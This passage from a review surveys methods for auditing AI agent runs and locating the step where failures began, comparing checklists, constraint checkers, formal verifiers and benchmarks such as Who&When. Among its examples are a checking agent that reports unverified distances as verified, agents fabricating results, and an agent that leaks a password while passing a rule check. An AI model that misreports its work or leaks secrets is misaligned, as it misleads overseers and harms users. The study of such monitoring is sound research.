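The program can't repeat the assistant's misreading, but a language model wrote it, and it doesn't quite match its plain-language description. The description refers to the latest lookup of the T-shirt, but the code uses the latest lookup of any product, so if the assistant had looked up a lamp after the T-shirt and before replying, the program would have counted lamps. If no number comes directly before "available", the code uses the first number in the message, which could be a price. If the assistant gives a count without having looked anything up, the code stops with an error instead of reporting a violation, as the description requires. A reviewer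 who reads only the description would miss all three faults.

### A judge that can overrule the log

Barke and colleagues warn the judge that some violations may be false alarms and let it overrule them. They instruct it to find the first failure in the run, check whether the agent later recovered, and move on to the next failure if it did. They also give it a list of nine kinds of failure to choose from and, in some versions, yes/no questions for telling them apart.

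The T-shirt run shows why the first violation can't simply be taken as the answer. Annotators also marked a failure at step 3, where the assistant broke the shop's policy by giving product information without first verifying the user's identity. But Barke and colleagues present the run as an example of a misread tool output, at step 7.

The log can also mislead the judge. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a connection fault, but most of the logged violations concerned whether the agent had used the right query and cluster, which suggested a badly formed query instead of a system failure. In a Magentic-One run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. AgentRx focused on a later problem, a content-policy block at step 51. In an optional stage, a model removes doubtful constraints before the judge sees their results.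 This might help in the first case but not the second, where the violation was genuine.

### Turning the user's request into a checklist

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, take their checks from the user's instruction. They trained small models to assess agents that use websites. Before the run, the model reads the instruction and the address of the starting page, and writes a short checklist of subgoals. At each step, it marks every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for a proposed action, taking earlier steps into account. The score for the action is the average over the L items:

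score = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

P is the probability the model gives to each label. If the model is certain that one of four items is done, one is in progress and two are not done, the score is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. Kim and colleagues use the scores to choose between possible actions, but the same kind of list could be used for a recorded run, since writing it requires only the request and the starting page.

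The checklist items are deliberately coarse. Two filters on a shopping site become one item, "filtering", so that an agent can apply them in any order without penalty. However, errors between items can go unnoticed. A checklist for the lunch order might have the items "find the sign-up sheet", "order one lunch for each confirmed person" and "report the cost". None covers the saved note, so the first violation appears at step 5, two steps after the error.

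A request also contains little information about the website. Kim and colleagues list invented checklist items among their three most frequent sources of error, such as a filter or customer-reviews section that the site doesn't have. No agent can satisfy such an item. The training data may contribute to these errors. GPT-4o wrote some of the training checklists with access to a recording of a human's run, which Kim and colleagues say greatly improved them. The trained model has no such recording when it writes a checklist for a new task.

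Their tests show how much the quality of the checklist matters. The table gives the percentage of steps at which GPT-4o, used as a judge, ranked the correct action above four wrong ones. Mind2Web and WebArena are collections of web tasks. The reference checklists came with the test.

| Test | No checklist | GPT-4o's own checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 28.8 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
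| Mind2Web, new websites | 26.4 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 33.6 | 36.9 | 51.3 |
| WebArena | 37.7 | 34.8 | 53.6 |

The reference checklists helped much more than the ones GPT-4o wrote for itself. On WebArena, GPT-4o did slightly worse with its own checklists than with none, a difference of two steps out of 69. The comparison with no checklist is also imperfect, because GPT-4o then rated each action from 1 to 5 instead of marking items. Training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of checklist. The larger of the two models Kim and colleagues trained lost 1.5 to 9.2 points when it used its own checklists instead of the reference ones, while GPT-4o lost 7.1 to 19.6 points.

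### Holding the agent to its own plan

Some agents write a plan before they start, and a judge can check whether they followed it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this check plan adherence and includes it in a set of LLM judges that compare an agent's goal, plan and actions. The judge copies the plan from the log, goes through the actions, and cites each place where the agent skipped, reordered or replaced a planned step. If the agent wrote a new plan during the run, the judge checks later actions against the new plan. The judge then gives a score from 0 to 3, and a missing step counts against the agent even if the final answer was no worse for it.

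An agent can get full marks for adherence while carrying out a bad plan. If the lunch agent planned to order a lunch for every name on the sheet, it followed its plan perfectly when it ordered 18 lunches. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and use a separate judge to assess whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools.

Many errors have nothing to do with leaving the plan. Jia and colleagues sorted 281 errors that annotators had marked in 59 runs of a research agent, allowing more than one kind per error. Only 65 errors involved plan adherence and 14 involved plan quality, so a perfect adherence check would have missed more than three quarters of the errors. The actual adherence judge caught 58 of the 65, but only 52 percent of the errors it flagged matched an adherence error in the human labels. Jia and colleagues think the true precision is higher, because the annotators had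 missed some errors.

The method also needs a visible plan. Jia and colleagues could not use it on a coding agent or on Snowflake's data-analysis agent because neither logged its planning. They prompt the judge not to infer a missing plan from the agent's actions, which is sensible because the agent would always adhere to a plan inferred that way.

### Conditions written with hindsight

Someone who knows how a run ended can write conditions that the agent had no way to check. Suppose the caterer canceled the lunch order a day later because of a burst pipe. A reviewer who has read the whole log might write "the chosen caterer can deliver on Friday" and mark step 5 as violated, though the agent had seen no sign of a problem by then. That condition might help a developer who wants a backup caterer next time, but it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. Later information can also expose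 real mistakes, as when a second lookup shows that the agent copied an address wrongly from the first.

Jia and colleagues try to keep hindsight out by telling their plan-quality judge, which receives the whole run, to assess the original plan without considering anything the agent did. Barke and colleagues' step-by-step mode, described above, is stricter. The model that writes the dynamic constraints receives only the run up to the current step, so it can't use what came later. In a cheaper one-shot mode, the model reads the complete run and writes all its constraints at once.

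The results for step-by-step generation are mixed, although Barke and colleagues report that it consistently does better than one-shot generation. When the judge had both the violations and the yes/no questions, it found the exact step in 61.5 percent of runs from two earlier datasets with step-by-step generation, against 50.4 percent with one-shot. The two modes tied on Flash, and one-shot was ahead by 3.4 points on τ-bench and 0.8 points on Magentic-One. On Magentic-One, the judge's answer was on average 12.4 steps from the right one with step-by-step generation and 14.1 with one-shot. Barke and colleagues cite an improvement from 22.5 steps to 12.4, but the 22.5 comes from a judge that had no violations to read.

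They attribute the advantage to long logs, where a model reading everything at once loses track of details. That fits the average distances on Magentic-One, but the large gain in exact matches came from runs with a median length of only 10 steps, compared with 33 for Magentic-One. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of hindsight, because in the step-by-step mode the model generates new constraints at every step, which gives it many more chances to write a useful one.

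Even in the step-by-step mode, AgentRx's final answer depends on hindsight. The judge has to read the whole run, because an error is critical only if the agent never recovers from it. *AgentForesight* (2026) separates this kind of diagnosis from online auditing, in which an auditor sees only the steps so far and decides after each one whether to let the agent continue or raise an alarm. It argues that a method built for finished failures can't simply be applied to each partial run, because such a method assumes that the run failed. AgentRx's judge has this limitation, since it is prompted to explain why the agent failed. The constraints don't assume failure, so a program like the T-shirt check could run as soon as the assistant had written its message, before the user acted on the wrong number.

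## What makes a natural-language condition checkable?

A condition can be relevant to a failure but useless as a check. For example, "The agent handled the sign-up sheet properly" covers the error in the lunch order, but validators have to guess what "properly" means and may guess differently. Conditions should meet four requirements, whether the agent writes them before acting or another system adds them later.

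| Requirement | Good condition | Bad condition |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns one observable change | The order contains 14 lunches | The agent has found the headcount, ordered lunch and reported the cost |
| The record is enough to decide it | The caterer's confirmation gives Friday as the delivery date | The caterer will deliver on time |
| It says when it applies | If an order costs more than $500, the agent has approval for it | The agent has approval for the order |
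| It is neither too abstract nor too fine | The saved headcount equals the number of rows marked "confirmed" | Too abstract: the headcount is under control. Too fine: the agent has read row 7 of the sheet |

### One change, at the right size

A condition describes a state, so an instruction such as "search for the caterer's price" doesn't qualify. An agent can search and find nothing, but "the agent's notes contain the caterer's price" is true only if the search worked. *World State Generator* applied this rule to its training data and discarded every repaired plan in which any state named an action.

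When one condition bundles several changes, a verdict that it was violated doesn't show which part failed. For example, the bundled condition in the table is violated if the agent orders the lunches but never reports the cost, but the verdict doesn't show that only the report is missing.

Jeong and colleagues report that in ScienceWorld, the conditions' level of detail mattered more than the length of the plan. Very abstract conditions confused the validator, while very fine-grained ones added model calls without improving accuracy. Conditions about a single observable state change worked most reliably. Jeong and colleagues give no figures for this, so it reflects their experience rather than an experimental result.

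One of Jeong and colleagues' own conditions described a change that couldn't be observed. Plans often included "The location of X is known to the agent", but no observation shows what an agent knows, and the object might be inside a closed container in a room the agent had not visited. Runs got stuck on this condition, so the researchers told the validator to accept it whenever the agent entered a new room, even if the object wasn't visible. The runs could then continue, but "certified" meant only that the agent had entered a new room.

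They also say that continuous quantities are hard to express. "The water is getting hot" has no clear point at which it becomes true, though a threshold such as "the thermometer reads at least 100 °C" would give it one.

### Enough evidence, and a stated scope

*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari et al., 2026) focuses on questions that a human auditor could answer from the record alone. One such question is "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The question "Does this response comply with all relevant SEC regulations?" doesn't qualify, because the auditor would first have to work out which of the US securities regulator's rules are relevant and what each one requires. The paper also excludes questions that need outside knowledge, purely subjective judgments, and outcomes that take a long time to appear.

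Their audit of a set of compliance labels shows why a condition should say when it applies. Three of the paper's authors judged 75 items, each asking whether an AI system's response met some legal duty. They could answer yes, no or not applicable, but had no instructions on when each duty applied. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 65 to 73 percent of the items. The three also disagreed with the existing label on 18 items, and on 12 of those they chose "not applicable" where the label was "no". They then relabeled 35 of the disputed items with the conditions of each duty written out. Pairwise kappa was 0.73 to 0.91 on these items, up from 0.49 to 0.60 on the full set, though some of the improvement may come from seeing the items a second time.

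AgentRx's guards serve this purpose in code. In a natural-language condition, an "if" clause can do the same work.

### Two meanings of "not applicable"

Pitis and colleagues use three verdicts: yes, no, and N/A. Consider the question "Does the response disclose that it is AI-generated?"

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a trip, and the reply begins by saying that it comes from an AI assistant | Yes |
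| The same request, and the reply goes straight to the suggestions | No |
| Another program requests flight data, and no person sees the reply | N/A: the duty to disclose doesn't apply |
| The log doesn't show whether the "user" is a person or another agent | N/A: the record can't settle whether the duty applies |

An N/A doesn't distinguish the flight-data case, which a reviewer can ignore, from the unclear log, which a reviewer may need to investigate. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the precondition as a separate question, which here would be "Is a person reading the reply?" A "no" would mean that the rule doesn't apply, and an N/A would mean that the log is incomplete.

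In two of the benchmarks, every N/A label marks a rule that didn't apply, while in a third, on contracts, all 903 mark a point that the contract doesn't address. A good score on one kind of N/A label is therefore weak evidence about performance on the other.

### Many questions about one record

Checking narrow questions one at a time takes a lot of compute, because a judge has to reread the same long record for each one. Pitis and colleagues built the Verifier Foundation Model (VFM) to avoid this repeated reading. The larger of its two versions has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

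1. The model reads the context and the text to be checked once, and stores the result.
2. Each question branches off from that stored result. A mask lets the model use the shared record and the question itself, but none of the other questions.
3. At the end of each question, the model gives probabilities for yes, no and N/A.

Checking a record of 4,000 tokens against 1,000 questions of 32 tokens each would mean processing about 4 million tokens if the model reread the record for every question, but only 36,000 if it read the record once. The VFM reads it once and finishes in 1.8 seconds on one data-center chip. This speed is not unique to the VFM, since an ordinary model that answers in one token was just as fast when both ran on server software that stores shared text. The mask also makes each verdict independent of the others, so adding a question can't hide a violation that the model would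 otherwise have caught, though it does add another chance of a false alarm.

Pitis and colleagues trained the model on CriteriaBank, a collection of 394,000 labeled examples with about 321,000 different questions, then trained it further for each test. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is the best.

| Test | VFM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Invented compliance cases, regulations seen in training | 88.8% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
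| Invented cases from health care and payments, not seen in training | 77.7% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
| INSURE-Dial: 50 real calls about insurance benefits | 86.5% accuracy | Same base model without CriteriaBank: 87.0% |
| DynaBench: 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each | 0.885 F1 | Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters: 0.922 |

The VFM outperformed GPT-5.4 partly because it could learn from its training labels when a duty applies, whereas GPT-5.4 had to infer this from the question.

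Results were weakest on the insurance calls, where CriteriaBank brought no benefit. Without the extra training, an earlier version of the model never answered N/A, although that was the right answer for a third of the questions. Even after training, the models of this size marked 19 to 26 percent of the real violations as passes.

On DynaBench, the VFM ranked the broken rule first in 97.6 percent of the failing dialogues and in the top three in all of them. Passing its top three rules to the Gemma judge raised the F1 to 0.946. The ranking identifies which rule the agent broke, but not the step where it did so.

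Language models also wrote the CriteriaBank labels. Two models judged each example, and a third settled disagreements. To test the labels, three of the paper's authors judged 75 examples without seeing the labels. Four examples could not be matched to the final collection and two split the annotators three ways, which left 69. The labels agreed with the human majority on 61 of the 69 (88.4 percent), though a sample this small leaves a margin of about 79 to 94 percent. Labels from the model that had generated the examples agreed with the majority on only 73.9 percent. Where all three people agreed, the CriteriaBank labels matched their answer 95.8 percent of the time, so many of the mismatches were on questions that people also found hard.

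### From a broad rule to narrow questions

Operators usually write broad rules, which need to be translated before a validator like the VFM can use them. For DynaBench, GPT-5.4 turned "Never use emojis" into "Did the agent use emojis?" and split compound rules into one question per branch, giving about 1.5 questions per rule.

The best wording for a condition depends on the validator that will judge it, since splitting the rules helped one validator and hurt another. An earlier version of the VFM scored 0.850 with the split questions and 0.727 with one question per rule, partly because more questions gave it more chances to flag a violation. The Gemma judge, which reads all the rules together and returns a single verdict, fell from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 with the split ones, and became less likely to fail a dialogue.

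Translating a rule into questions can also lose part of it. Pitis and colleagues show how about 115 words on users' wellbeing, from the published instructions for Anthropic's Claude, become six questions. None of the six covers the excerpt's general statement that Claude cares about people's wellbeing, so a cold, dismissive reply could pass them all if it gave no harmful advice and the user's wellbeing was not in doubt. One of the questions is whether any medical information in the reply is accurate. A validator usually can't decide that from the conversation, so the question fails the paper's own requirement that the record be enough to answer it.

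Even a complete translation of a rule covers only what the rule's author thought of. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent that must read an email before answering it. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and then sends the answer. The check passes because the order is correct. The paper suggests listing the allowed actions and flagging everything else, which would catch the leak but also flag harmless actions that nobody had listed.

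Checking the translation in small pieces seems to help. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that rewrites a written procedure as explicit steps, each with declared inputs and outputs. One procedure sends a patient to complex care if the risk score is high or the patient has recently needed acute treatment, and an agent could easily read that "or" as "and". ARTIC makes each condition a separate step. Because a language model does the rewriting, ARTIC also compares small parts of the new version with the original and tests both on made-up cases. Without this validation, the agents' task completion rate was 16 percentage points lower, which is indirect evidence about the accuracy of the translation.

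### Lean4Agent: proofs where possible

Formal languages avoid the ambiguity of ordinary ones because each statement has a fixed meaning, and a program can work out what follows from it. But someone has to define the terms. *World State Generator* notes that PDDL, a formal planning language, requires a person to write a new set of symbols for every domain.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, where possible and other methods elsewhere. Before a run, a language model adds preconditions and postconditions to each step of the agent's workflow, or written plan, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever later ones need. In one faulty workflow, the step that verified a software fix needed evidence from an earlier step but ran without access to the conversation that contained it.

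The proof rests on an assumption that a language model can achieve a step's postconditions whenever its preconditions hold. A workflow can therefore pass and still fail when an agent runs it. After the run, the system tests the assumption against the trajectory, using a different checker for each kind of condition:

| Condition | Checker |
|---|---|
| It has a precise definition in Lean, such as "the output is JSON that fits this schema" | A Lean proposition |
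| It depends on something outside Lean, such as whether a web address responds | A Python program |
| It has only a description in ordinary language | An LLM judge |

For conditions of the last kind, Lean confirms little more than that the variable exists. In a workflow made up mostly of such conditions, an LLM judge would produce the verdicts, even though the workflow would look like a formal proof.

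Wang and colleagues compared workflows that passed the check before the run with workflows that failed it, using three of each per test. Across five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3 percent of 50 hard software problems, while the failing ones solved 43.5 percent. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. The check seems to pick out better workflows, but with so few of them, the passing ones may have been more carefully written in other respects.

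They also reviewed all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows by hand and found 36 errors, or 2.5 percent. In 34 of these, the condition was too permissive. Correcting the errors changed none of the 12 results, but an overly permissive condition can cause false accepts when a validator applies it to a run.

### FormalJudge: compiling a request into Dafny

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to finished runs. It uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, and Z3, a solver that determines whether logical statements hold. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival.

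1. A language model breaks the request into small facts to look up. Each should be answerable with yes or no, visible in the record, and decidable from a small part of it.
2. A program reads whatever it can directly from structured tool outputs, and a language model extracts the rest. The flight costs $450 and arrives on March 16. The hotel costs $300 and starts on March 15.
3. The system writes the requirements in Dafny. The total must be at most 800, and if there is a flight, the check-in date must be no earlier than the arrival date.
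4. Z3 evaluates them. The total of $750 is within budget, but March 15 is earlier than March 16, so the run fails.

The verdict is right, but the user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the arrival day, and the formal version also accepts any later day. A booking starting on March 18 would pass and leave the traveler without a room for two nights. Z3 can't detect this because it receives only the Dafny version. Zhou and colleagues trace most of their remaining errors to the same two steps, breaking down the request and extracting the facts.

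The table averages their accuracy figures over seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

| Test | LLM judge | LLM judge that can write Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: unsafe behavior | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench: users' requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers: made-up results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which each judged every run three times. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge under test and one of the three voters. The ordinary judges in the table had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain FormalJudge's lead over them, but there are no human labels to confirm that the lead reflects better verdicts.

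Zhou and colleagues attribute Dafny's advantage over Python to mathematical proof, arguing that a Python script tests specific cases while Dafny proves a property for all inputs. Such a proof is useful for a program that will run many times. In a finished run, however, the inputs are fixed numbers, and Python can establish that 750 is less than 800 as reliably as Dafny can. The advantage may instead come from splitting the request into small facts, which the Python judge was not required to do. Giving the same facts to a Python program would show which explanation is right, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

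### Code or ordinary language?

A check written in code always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, and a reviewer can read and rerun it. Persuasive wording in the agent's final message doesn't affect a program that compares two dates. Jeong and colleagues use code for TravelPlanner because its rules about prices and room types have exact definitions.

But many useful conditions have no exact definition. Barke and Murali give the example of a cooking agent that must not use rotten food. Even if the rule is written formally, a fallible model may have to decide what counts as rotten. A formal rule can also give different verdicts on the same run, depending on when the log records an event. Another of their rules forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and hands it to a helper. The run obeys the rule if the log records the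 release before the helper starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the helper finishes.

Ordinary language covers these cases without new symbols for each task, so Jeong and colleagues leave most of ScienceWorld to a language model. But the model's verdict can change with the wording, as the Gemma judge's did, which makes it harder to verify.

A single condition can require both judgment and calculation. Suppose one person wrote "yes, unless my train is late" on the sign-up sheet instead of choosing "confirmed" or "declined". A language model, or the office worker, has to decide whether that counts as a confirmation. A program should then count the confirmations and compare the total with the order. If the model also did the counting and returned 18, Z3 could prove that an order for 18 lunches was correct even if the model had miscounted.

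## Does a failed run have one step at which it went wrong?

Many failed runs contain several steps that a careful reader could blame, and the right choice depends on what "went wrong" means. In this longer version of the lunch order, an ordering agent works with a checking agent:

| Step | Agent | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordering | Open the sign-up sheet for last month's workshop | 9 names |
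| 2 | Ordering | Notice the date and open Friday's sheet | 18 names: 14 "confirmed", 4 "declined" |
| 3 | Ordering | Save a note: "18 people confirmed" | Note saved |
| 4 | Checking | Compare the note with the sheet and approve it | Approval saved |
| 5 | Ordering | Order 18 lunches | Order accepted; no changes or cancellations |
| 6 | Ordering | Tell the user that 18 lunches are on order | The user replies that only 14 people are coming |

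Four common targets give different answers for this run:

| Target | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first error | 1 | The agent opened the wrong sheet, though it corrected this at step 2 |
| The first unrecoverable error | 3 or 5 | The agents never recovered from the wrong note, but they could have done so until the order went through |
| The step whose correction would have saved the run | 3, 4 or 5 | A correct note, a rejected note or an order for 14 would each have been enough |
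| The step where the damage became visible | 6 | The user's reply is the first outward sign of a problem |

"Unrecoverable" can mean that the agents did not recover or that they could not have recovered. Barke and colleagues use the first sense, defining the critical failure step as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Here, that is step 3.

Looking for the first error is a poor way to locate a failure because agents often correct their mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 percent of successful coding-agent runs had recovered from at least one error. The study also labeled three steps in each of 1,184 failed runs. The median position was step 7 for the error that decided the outcome, about step 12 for the point after which the agent no longer recovered, and about step 16 for the first visible sign of failure.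 The median failed run had 27 steps.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. The researchers place the point of no recovery at step 6, when the agent committed to the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23. The agent could presumably still have moved its files after step 6, and the researchers say they call a run unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery.

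### How Who&When's experts chose a step

Much of the later work on locating failures uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One and 126 from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task. The label is meant to be the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run after someone corrects step t. For a failed run, the target is

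t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The answer depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make step 1 the answer for the lunch order, because opening the right sheet and then doing everything else correctly produces 14 lunches. *ReCast* (2026) instead defines the target step by letting the system continue by itself after the correction. The ordering agent would then probably misread the sheet again, and the answer would be step 3.

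Three expert annotators divided the logs among themselves and marked 15 to 30 percent of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, then reviewed one another's work, spending about 84 hours in total. Under their guideline, they were to choose the most responsible agent first and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, and the guideline allowed "some subjectivity".

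This procedure can pick a different step than the formula does. An expert who held the checking agent most responsible for the lunches would label step 4, even though correcting step 3 would have made the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe re-running any task with the mistake corrected, so the labels record what experts believed a correction would have done.

Barke and colleagues chose a different step from Who&When for one of the Magentic-One runs, in which the agents had to find and search a PDF. Who&When labels step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not reach the documents. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, later switched to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the file to one location and then tried to read it from another that did not exist. Barke and colleagues labeled that error, at step 33, because the system had recovered from the earlier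 errors.

Both labels may be right under their own definitions. An error can still be a cause of what follows even if the agent recovers from it. If the browsing agent had opened the PDF at step 3, the run might never have reached the faulty download.

### How far do experts agree?

Barke and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.89, but it doesn't show whether people agree on the step. It is the average for three pairs of annotators (0.93, 0.87 and 0.90) on 30 runs from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One. In their introduction, they describe it as agreement on "step localization and failure attribution". Where they explain the calculation, however, they treat it as evidence that the annotators used the list of failure kinds consistently, and they report no separate figure for the choice of step. Two people could both blame a misread tool output but choose different steps.

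Other groups have measured agreement on steps. The two annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. But both reviewed a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them toward the same answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, report first-round agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two annotators. They describe dividing the runs among three annotators, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover.

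Agreement was much lower when experts could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MP-Bench from 289 runs. Three experts independently judged whether each step had helped cause the failure, explained why, and wrote what the agent should have done instead.

| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
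|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, another expert chosen at random had marked it too only about 48 percent of the time. In et al. attribute the differences to different ideas of a correct run. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the first blames a step that the second considers sound.

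Some of the disagreement probably has simpler causes. An expert who reads a 33-step log can overlook an error, and the researchers deliberately gave no guidance on which point of view to take. A stricter definition might have made the experts agree more, as the written-out duties did for the compliance labels of Pitis and colleagues. MP-Bench therefore leaves open whether experts would disagree as much when asked for the critical failure step, but it does show that a single label hides judgments that other qualified people would make differently.

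In and colleagues keep all the experts' marks and rank the steps by how many experts chose them, so a developer can start with the steps that every expert chose. A ranking also suits step-level checks, which can report several violated conditions in one run. Long runs often contain many errors. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, an average of almost seven per run.

### What each agent could see

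Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to choose a step. Suppose the log of the lunch order recorded only what each agent wrote, not what it received. If the checking agent had the sheet, its approval at step 4 was its own mistake. If it had only the note, it had nothing to compare the number with, and the fault was in how the system passed on information.

The Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not the exact prompts and message history that each agent received. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably identify a failure step in at least 21 percent of its runs. For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, they recorded the full inputs, the tool results and the set-up of each system in 220 failed runs. They then had a GPT-4o agent look for the failure step.

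| What the searching agent could read | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 30% |
| Full trace without the system's set-up | 23% |
| Full trace without the agents' inputs | 19% |
| Outputs only | 17% |

The annotators had the full traces when they chose the labels, so some of this drop was to be expected. The drop still means that a wrong answer on an outputs-only log may be due to missing information as much as to a poor method.

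TraceElephant also uses a different target, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, Chen and colleagues blame the step where that agent misses it. For the lunch order, that is step 4. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every possible continuation to fail. The ordering agent could still have reread the sheet before placing the order, so under this definition the answer is step 5. Step 3 would be the right answer by Barke and colleagues' standard but wrong by both of these.

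### Where the wrong belief began

The step that experts label often comes after the agents first adopted a wrong belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from a second public collection. For each run, they looked for the origin, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. They compared it with Who&When's label only afterwards.

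| Origin compared with Who&When's label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 37 |
| Same step | 40 |
| Later | 11 |

When the origin came before the labeled step, the median gap was three steps. Usually, a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents only acted on it at the labeled step. In most of the 11 runs with a later origin, the labeled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, as in the PDF run. The earlier origins don't prove that the experts were mistaken, because they were answering a different question for Who&When.

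In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the log when the error first appeared, just as the 14 confirmations were on the sheet before the ordering agent wrote 18.

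This is encouraging for step-level checks, since a check that compares a belief with the record would have had a contradiction to detect. But the study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs also contain ignored contradictions. If they often do, a check that flags every contradiction would also flag many successful runs.

The annotator was also a language model, a separate instance of Claude that read each run and filled in a form with 38 fields. Wang and colleagues have no figures on how often people would agree with it, and it expressed high confidence in only 38 of its records. A reader can check its answers, because each one that names a step points to a specific place in the log. The percentages are still less certain than counts by several human annotators would be.

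In 34 of the 95 runs, the annotator recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. Suppose the ordering agent had also asked for delivery on Thursday. Correcting only the number or only the day would still leave a failed order. *DCFA* (2026) covers such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which requires some way to measure partial failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) keeps a single step and acknowledges that this simplifies failures with several causes or no clear starting point.

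### Runs that the surrounding software ended

Some of the failed runs in Who&When ended because of something outside the agents. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search of all 184 logs, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and crashed it. In 25 of these, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When attributes the failure to the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and to another agent, usually the web-browsing one, in the other 21.

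An agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the crash removed any chance to repair it, so an error the agents might have fixed becomes one they did not recover from.

The problem also affects AgentRx's benchmark, because Barke and colleagues took their 44 Magentic-One runs from the same 58. They left out only 14, so their set includes at least 12 of the crashed runs. In the run with the missing PDF, AgentRx wrongly focused on a content-policy block at step 51. Barke and colleagues say that the orchestrator gave an unsupported final answer after the block, but the script may have written that answer.

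### Testing a correction

Correcting a step and running the rest again is a more direct way to find out whether that step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want researchers to restore the run at the step in question, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue.

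A run restored from a saved state can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test in which tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but then behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent did. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every difference. Without checking for such differences, a researcher could mistake a change that came from chance for the effect of a correction.

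Re-running may also fail to identify a single step. When Chen and colleagues tested corrections this way, they checked only the next three steps, because flaws in a system's design can make a run fail later even after a correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) drops the label and credits a diagnosis if its proposed correction works when replayed. This shows a developer where an intervention would have helped, which may not be where the error began. For the lunch order, rejecting the note at step 4 would earn credit even though the error entered at step 3.

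### Faulty steps in a successful run

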